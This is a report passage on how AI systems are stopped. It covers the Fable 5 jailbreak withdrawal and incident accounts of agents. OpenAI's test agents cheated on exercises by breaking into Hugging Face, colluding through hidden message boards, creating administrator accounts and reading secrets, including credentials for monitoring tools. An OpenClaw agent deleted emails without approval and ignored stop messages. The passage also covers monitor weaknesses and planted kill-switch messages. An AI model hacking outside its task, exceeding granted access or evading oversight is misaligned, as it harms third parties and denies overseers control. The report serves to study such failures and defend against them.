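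Missing information may not be the whole explanation. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal. The demand reportedly made at 1 p.m. had also covered every user. If officials wanted a complete stop all along, even a perfect check of nationality and location would not have achieved their aim, though it would have complied with the letter.

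Responders to a future emergency could face the same problem with other categories. A host can cut off only "hospitals" or "users under 18" if its records show who belongs to those groups, and collecting more records in advance reduces users' privacy. A host that knows which groups it can identify could at least tell the government before anyone drafts the order.

### The return, and whether the stop was needed

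Restarting took far longer than stopping. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency said its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and agency heads approved them one by one.

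Mythos 5 came back first. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could enforce this limit because a host can recognise organisations by their accounts. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had promised only to restore it on partner clouds as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on AWS the same day.

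The slow return was partly deliberate. Anthropic could not restart the models without government approval, and a stop that the company could undo the next morning would have left no time to fix the fault. Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. In over 99% of cases, the classifier now blocks the technique Amazon had found, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

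Whether the withdrawal was necessary is still disputed. Only one task in Amazon's report involved exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including older and smaller ones of its own, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day. White House officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

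The stop took a commercial product away from its users for almost three weeks. It was spurious if Anthropic was right, but if the officials were right it was necessary and came a day after the warning. Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence, though Anthropic's comparison is specific and the government has not published anything as detailed in reply. An administration official argued that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, the threat depended on how much capability a jailbreak might eventually release, which cannot be determined by testing one technique on weaker models.

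Companies and officials could argue less during an incident if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a severity scale. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but the proposal sets no score at which a model should be taken offline.

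### Pressure to keep a model running

Anthropic had a lot to lose. Herrera and Nolan report that it was valued at $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX competed for its customers. Axios' *Scoop* reports that developers found automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. If a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, its users may switch to a less safe one.

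The suspension of Fable 5 would probably have done more damage a year later. GitHub was still rolling out the model when it had to suspend it, and administrators at business customers had to turn it on before anyone there could use it. But companies can come to depend on a model quickly. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. A company that sets deadlines based on that speed cannot meet them without the model.

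OpenAI first had to reverse a change to GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, the update had reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback finished about four days after the update had reached everyone, even though nobody fought to keep the update and OpenAI had a recent version to return to.

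On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, some because they had built work around the old model and others because they missed its warmer manner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have it back. That November, seven lawsuits in California alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

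OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, so the reversal does not prove that it would have restored a model it had withdrawn as dangerous. Just over six months passed between the first removal and the last, even though OpenAI controlled the servers and could remove the model from the menu in an afternoon. Technical obstacles therefore had little to do with the delay. The users who objected were a small share of the total. A company considering withdrawing a model for safety reasons would hear from such users immediately, but the people protected by the withdrawal might never know that it had protected them.

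### Six months for the government, 90 minutes for Anthropic

The US government gave itself much more time to stop using a model when it was the customer. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but he gave the Defense Department and other agencies that already relied on it six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was to allow a smooth move to another supplier. His department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company before.

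The "immediate" stop therefore exempted the users who would have found stopping hardest. Agencies may not have followed the rest of the order either. Gadget Review's *The White House Is Softening on Anthropic After Mythos Changed the Stakes* reports that some agencies were testing Anthropic's models in April, while the ban was still in force, though it names none. That month, the White House chief of staff and Bessent met Amodei while the government was fighting his company in court, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and officials wanted that ability.

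The two deadlines are not directly comparable, because the February order ended a contract dispute and the June order responded to a reported flaw. But officials had described Anthropic as a risk to national security in both cases. Allowing six months makes sense if stopping abruptly would do more harm than continued use, and any hospital or bank might make the same judgement about its own AI systems. If each important user gets a similar exception, a model could stay in service long after everyone has agreed that it should be withdrawn. Whether Anthropic could have switched off a copy inside a classified network during those months is a separate question, which depends on who controls the machines.

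### Falling back to a weaker model

Users have less reason to resist a shutdown if they can switch to something else. Under a proposal known as safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to plan and test that switch for each important use. The replacement would usually be an older or weaker model that people have more reason to trust, and otherwise ordinary software or staff.

Suppose a bank uses a model to look for intruders on its network, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are helping to plan an attack. The developer would alert the bank and send the bank's requests to an older model, with instructions adapted to that model. The bank would bring in staff to check the older model's work, and the developer would watch more closely for misuse until it had dealt with the threat. Both would have practised this beforehand. The argument for requiring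 such preparation is that a developer earns the profits from keeping a model running but bears only part of the cost of a disaster, so it will tend to spend too little on being able to shut the model down.

The Fable 5 withdrawal was an unplanned trial of falling back to an earlier model. Willison's log ended with an error message that included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. He switched, and the next day he used it to find several promising solutions to a database problem. For most customers, though, falling back in June meant returning to the tools they had used the previous Monday. It would be harder after staff and software had spent a year adapting to a stronger model.

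The first difficulty is that the fallback model may have the same fault. Anthropic argued that the June stop was unnecessary because Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit as Fable 5. If that behaviour was dangerous, moving users to Opus 4.8 would not have removed it. A weaker model helps when the danger comes from abilities it lacks, but it may not help when the danger comes from a training flaw that the developer repeated, or from the passwords and tools that an agent keeps whichever model it uses.

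Fallback models can also share equipment. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that on 17 June, while Fable 5 was suspended, both models had elevated errors for about two hours. Six days later, a fault affected several Claude models and five of Anthropic's products at once, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). A customer that had moved from Fable 5 to one Claude model and kept another in reserve could have lost both.

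Shared faults matter as much for hosted models as they do for duplicate valves. If a company's main model and its fallback are each unavailable 1% of the time and their faults are independent, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If one fault in ten affects both, they are down at once for more than nine hours a year.

The fallback model also needs enough capacity for the extra traffic. If the withdrawn model handled 60% of a host's requests and the fallback handled 40%, the fallback suddenly has to take two and a half times its usual traffic. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5. The timing suggests a rush of displaced users, but it may have been a coincidence. The log lists no cause, and it shows elevated errors on at least one Claude model on each of the previous five days.

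Supporters of safe fallback can answer much of this. Withdrawing a model frees the chips that ran it, and a weaker model often needs fewer chips per request, so the host should have enough capacity once it has loaded the fallback onto them. Until then, it can serve hospitals and emergency services first. Customers can also keep a fallback from another company, which is less likely to have the same fault. On 16 July, errors on Fable 5 affected Copilot for about four and a half hours, peaking at almost 31% of requests. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that users could avoid the errors by choosing another model.

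Some of the tools needed to replace a withdrawn model are already in everyday use. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic now sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of technical documentation for a later version, lists two approved fallbacks for refused requests. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* explains that customers can set up automatic switching between models. Because these features run all the time, companies learn whether they work. However, they mostly handle one request at a time, so they don't test whether the fallback models have enough capacity for a mass withdrawal.

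Automatic switching also makes some shutdowns less effective. If an agent is doing harm, a fallback that takes over within seconds lets it continue with a different model. The error that Willison received would have halted a simple program until someone changed its settings. That is inconvenient for a customer with legitimate work to finish, but useful if nobody yet knows what the agent has been doing. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown. A good plan would list which tasks should move to another model at once and which should wait for a person to review them. Claims processing could probably move at once, but an agent with access to the payment system should wait.

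## Incident reports: AI agents and driverless cars that did not stop cleanly

In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials argued about harm that Fable 5 might do. Companies and regulators have published accounts of several other cases, in which somebody had to stop an AI system that was already causing trouble. Some involved agents on computer networks, and others involved cars on public roads.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

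In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises, and those that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

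Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells to the public.

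OpenAI was still testing these agents, so strictly speaking they were not deployed systems. They should have been easier to stop than deployed ones, because OpenAI had trained the models and ran the tests itself, and no customer depended on the agents.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When the company published this account on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried out the attack or who was running it. Calcalist reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters the intrusion had lasted from 11 to 13 July.

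Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. They first tried AI models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A company that relies on a hosted model to investigate an emergency could therefore have its requests blocked even when the model is working normally.

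Hugging Face's response may not have ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but they do not know why so many ended then. The first order to stop the runs in OpenAI's timeline came a week later. If the runs had reached a preset limit, the attack ended without anyone at OpenAI deciding to stop it.

Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its servers but could not stop agents running on OpenAI's servers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests attacked the company's own research systems.

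On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after staff investigating a separate alert had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies made the connection only when they compared evidence. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation.

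### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had three chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face, and a fourth warning came six days after it ended:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
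| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal server, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

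On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the monitoring worked and responders correctly identified the source, but the decision that followed was wrong. On 5 July, OpenAI took a damaged server offline but later restarted the tests that had damaged it. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the agents' message board, and by 8 July the agents had created another.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC and the first stops came about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An intruder might be able to use such credentials to interfere with the monitoring, although the agents had already triggered the alert by then.

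Ending the earlier runs did not remove the access keys they had left behind. On the same day, agents running on a different internal model found those keys and used them to regain administrator control of a server.

OpenAI did not have a complete list of what was running on the machines it controlled, and it then needed ten days to find everything it wanted to shut down. By 20 July, staff had blocked new runs of the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. Two days later, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been getting little use.

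Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the outside investigators did not check how quickly staff reacted. OpenAI had reasons to present its response favourably, but it also published several embarrassing facts, including the decision on 27 June.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

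OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. The monitors could have found warnings, because some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company without authorisation, and some refused to take part for that reason. Nobody was reading these warnings, as with the 97 emails at Knight Capital.

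The company now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. If a monitor detects dangerous behaviour, it automatically alerts researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 27 June, the test continued because staff did not think they needed to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, so the test stops when responders are unsure. This should reduce late decisions but cause more needless pauses. A needless pause does little harm in an internal test, but the same rule on a public service would cut off paying customers.

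The 30 minutes start when staff receive the alert. OpenAI separately aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered, so the whole process could take an hour. The events that Hugging Face recorded average about 240 an hour over three days. An agent could do considerable damage in an hour, though far less than in the eight days between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's alert.

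OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and monitors usually do well on cases their designers have already studied. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, so the pause rule matters as much as the monitor.

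Monitors can have weaknesses that their developers don't know about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, Scribner reports. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

To make stops faster, OpenAI is also developing tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type across the company, and a system that would end a test if nobody answered an alert. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues had found that AI companies' public documents did not name anyone with the power to pause a model.

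The shutdown delayed OpenAI's training work. The company paused part of the training of its newest models while it improved security, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. A company that shut down over a false alarm might face similar delays.

### A test at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident on 25 July, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests began taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

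Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, a broad precaution that is easier for a research body to take than for a company with customers.

The shutdown therefore took less than 2% of the time between the start and end of the activity. A shutdown twice as fast would have ended the activity half an hour sooner, but monitoring the agents as they worked might have ended it days sooner. AISI acknowledges this and is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope.

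### An agent that its owner could not stop by phone

OpenClaw is agent software that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting her emails without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she repeatedly sent it instant messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

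Yue later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologised and promised that this would not happen again, but the promise was no more reliable than the original instruction.

Yue's explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), was that the instruction to seek approval had disappeared during context compaction. In this process, agent software shortens the earlier part of a long session because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

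The software treated her messages as requests to the model, not as commands to halt. Ending the processes worked because it did not depend on how the model responded. A stop button in the phone app that ended them would have saved her the run. Depending on her email provider, she might also have been able to revoke the agent's access to her inbox from her phone, which would have stopped the deletions but left the agent running.

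Yue noticed the problem as it happened, wanted to stop it and had the right to do so. She also had much more expertise than most users. Her only difficulty was reaching the machine, which would have been harder for someone whose agent runs on a computer in another city.

In these three incidents, people noticed too late, decided not to act or lacked a control that worked from where they were. Some models have acted to avoid being shut down in laboratory tests, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that such resistance delayed the final stop in any of the three.

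### Cruise, 2023: a car that stopped and then moved

When a driverless car can no longer drive normally, it can stop where it is, pull over or continue to a safer place. The right choice depends on the traffic, the road and whether anyone is hurt. Engineers call the target state a minimal risk condition. It plays the same role as the safe state in a chemical plant, but the car has to select it within seconds.

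On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to move the car out of traffic. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash. But this car needed to stay still because the pedestrian might be under it, which a human driver would probably have realised.

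Cruise updated the software on 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. The original software already included a stop as one of two responses to a crash, but the car used the other because its software misclassified what had happened. A simple off switch would have worked better in this crash but could leave a car stopped in fast traffic in other crashes.

Taking the whole fleet off the road was slower. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service in other states too.

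The DMV had the authority to stop the cars, but it relied on Cruise for the evidence it needed to decide, which caused part of the delay. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended with the car's first stop, and that it did not receive the full video until 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet problems, and that they had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators that omitted the dragging.

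### Waymo, 2025: cars that stopped in the way

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The driverless car company Waymo had hundreds of cars in the area. Some stopped at or near junctions and added to the traffic jams.

Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes send a request for a person at a remote support centre to confirm that it is safe to proceed. These requests are usually rare enough for staff to answer quickly, but during the power cut so many cars sent them at once that some had to wait for a reply.

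This was a common-cause failure. A power cut, unlike a single broken traffic light, affects cars across the city and the people supporting them. The cars stopped under a cautious rule that works well for one car at a time, but so many stopped together that they blocked streets that other drivers and emergency vehicles needed.

Waymo suspended its service that evening, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It resumed service the next day. The driving software had to keep working until the cars were out of the way, because if Waymo had switched it off, people would have had to move each car.

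Waymo said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. It planned to give the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but it also removes some human checks that Waymo had considered worthwhile.

### Waymo, 2026: a stop limited to freeways

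Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 to stop its driverless freeway operations. The DMV acted after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

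The order covered only California, but by 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cars in Arizona, Florida and Texas could have had the same difficulty with construction zones, but California's DMV has no power over them, so stopping them was up to Waymo or the authorities in those states.

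Much of the service kept running because the cars could still use ordinary streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The order prohibited both commercial rides and driverless testing on California's freeways, but Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

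Waymo could make such a narrow stop because it knows which road each car is on and controls the routes. Anthropic had no comparable information about its users' nationalities when it withdrew Fable 5. Waymo's passengers could also still reach most destinations by slower roads.

A complete suspension might have done more harm than good if Waymo's cars are safer on city streets than the human drivers who would replace them, as the company says. Even then, a good average record would not show how the cars perform in freeway construction zones, which were the DMV's concern.

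Potter notes that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems, so the company had already decided once that its cars were ready to return. Without knowing whether both pauses had the same cause, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo restarted too early or ran into a new problem. A company that restarts a service needs to check more than whether the stop worked.

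### Late stops and bad stops

The agents and the cars failed in different ways:

| Case | Noticing | Stopping | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Alert eight days after the intrusion began; earlier warnings led to no stop | Began 5.5 hours after the alert; last version found after ten days | Late decision and incomplete list |
| AISI's agents | About three days | Within an hour | Late detection |
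| OpenClaw | While it was happening | When the owner reached the computer; time unpublished | No working remote control |
| Cruise | The car detected the crash immediately | Immediate, but the car then moved again | Wrong kind of stop |
| Waymo, power cut | Cars detected the dark lights | Cars stopped and waited for staff | Stops in the wrong place |
| Waymo, freeways | After repeated incidents | California order on 11 November; wider pause by 17 November | Six days between California and the rest |

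The agents either went unnoticed for days or kept going because their operators could not or did not stop them. The individual cars reacted within seconds but stopped in the wrong way or place. Much of the difference comes from design, since carmakers know that a car may crash or lose its way and build in sensors and automatic responses. OpenAI and AISI relied largely on general security tools and on people who had to work out what the alerts meant.

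The comparison is less clear-cut for whole fleets, because regulators and companies took days or weeks to restrict the cars, much as OpenAI took weeks to stop its agents after the first warnings. An automatic brake can stop a single car, but somebody has to decide whether the rest of the fleet has the same fault.

Adding automatic stops to agents would make them faster to halt but could introduce the problems seen with driverless cars. A monitor that stops an agent halfway through moving a company's records to another database might leave them split between the two. Developers would need to decide in advance what a safe state is for each kind of task. An immediate halt is almost certainly best for an agent attacking another company, but it may be better for one managing a hospital's appointments to finish the current booking and then hand over to staff.

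San Francisco's power cut also suggests a test for OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If a monitor flagged 700 agents at once, staff could not examine each one in half an hour, and the rule would require them to pause every agent they had not cleared. The company would want that in a real attack, but a faulty monitor could needlessly halt all its agents, including any that were helping to investigate the alarm. A company could rehearse this by sending its responders a large number of simulated alerts at once.

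### What single cases cannot show about frequency

These incidents prove that such failures can happen, but not how often. Yue's failed attempt became news partly because of her job, whereas users who stop an OpenClaw agent without difficulty have little reason to tell anyone. Incident reports, like software post-mortems, therefore don't include the total number of attempts.

Incidents that nobody notices are missing too. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. AISI began checking its past tests for similar behaviour. A cluster of disclosures may therefore mean that companies have started looking harder, rather than that agents have become harder to control. Some incidents are also recorded late. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's agent almost four months after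 the incident.

Counting agents does not show how common such behaviour is either. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information and often followed one another's plans, so they were not 700 independent cases. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%), but most of those actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Both organisations had also removed safeguards and set tasks that the agents found impossible or believed to be impossible by the intended route. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

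After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, so applying the July rate to ordinary users would greatly exaggerate the danger. The reduction does not show how reliably OpenAI could stop a model that still misbehaved.

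Researchers have better data on driverless cars than on AI agents because companies record how far the cars drive. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that, before it changed the software, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range despite detailed records. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark junctions is part of the data needed to calculate how often its cars stalled, but Waymo did not say in its explanation of the power cut how many cars got stuck or for how long.

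Changes made after an incident also make it a less reliable guide to the future. The recall changed the software in Cruise's cars, and OpenAI has changed its monitoring and rules. To find out how often AI incidents end in a stop, researchers have to collect many incidents under a consistent definition, including those that ended quietly.

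## Two measurements of stopping: coded AI incidents and a laboratory benchmark

Two research projects have measured how often AI systems stop. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, classified about 1,400 publicly reported incidents and found a stop in about a fifth of those he kept for analysis. In *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, Lee and Park (2026) gave agents hundreds of harmful tasks and measured how often a message planted on a web page made them halt. Their best message worked a little less than half the time on average. Neither figure is the chance that a stop will work in ordinary use.

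### Coding 1,400 incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. Perez used its May 2026 version, which contains 1,480 incidents going back to 2003 and predates both the Fable 5 withdrawal and the attack on Hugging Face. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 using the database's summary and up to eight reports on each incident.

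The models coded each incident for whether the AI system was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped it, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. They classified the AI as incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

Perez fixed the questions and categories before the coding began. He registered his rules for settling disagreements after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents, but before he applied the rules to the whole set. Seeing those disagreements could have influenced the rules, so when nothing else could settle a case, he chose the answer that went against his own argument, for example by counting a disputed stop as a stop.

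### Who stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 ended in several ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal of a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
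| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. So in most of the 241 cases, a company, court or agency had to decide to act. The 13% probably understates how useful technical cutoffs are, because a cutoff that works before anyone is hurt rarely makes the news.

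Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in California ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. He did record one when Uber suspended its driverless tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. The two decisions look alike, so the distinction between a stop and a late reaction depends partly on judgement.

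### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had one available but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something it required was missing. He classed the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 of these, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make others use it. In the remaining 126, the technology did not yet exist.

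His main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts used its scores for years after critics had documented errors and racial bias. It would have been easy to switch off, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else did so. A technical gap is more like the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, when the car's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. No legal order could have helped in the seconds before the collision.

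Overall, the missing element was legal in 80% of cases and technical in 20%, but this split reverses for some kinds of incident. The missing element was legal in 92% of cases with economic harm, 90% with societal harm and 83% with informational harm, but in only 20% of those with physical harm. It was legal in only 14% of cases involving agentic systems, a category in which Perez includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. In such cases, a law that lets a regulator order a stop would do little unless it also required someone to build the means to carry out the order.

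His published counts and percentages also make it possible to work out what happened to all 1,213 systems at each level of autonomy:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

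In 47 cases involving agentic systems, people had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. This was more common than having no way to stop it, as in the 30 cases in the last column, where better technology might have helped. This fits OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack, when staff traced a warning to a test and let the test continue.

Vehicles account for half of those 30 technical gaps and robots for another eight, while only six involve software agents. Six cases are far too few to establish what is usually missing when an office agent goes wrong. The physical harms are also mixed. Of their 51 technical gaps, 18 involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly concerning self-harm or medical advice. Perez did not preregister this breakdown and presents it as exploratory.

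### How far the coding can be trusted

In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but 0.32 is still modest.

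Many of the disagreements were about whether a stop was available or the authority to compel one was missing. If a company could switch off its own system but nobody could require it to, one coder might choose the first description and another the second. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, so the division of those incidents into 340 and 632 is uncertain, as is the finding that unused stops were more common among agents. Perez settled the models' disagreements about agentic systems himself.

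Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding in five.

The finding that most incidents involved no stop is more robust. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded the same way, and it rises to about 86% if the disputed cases are coded the other way.

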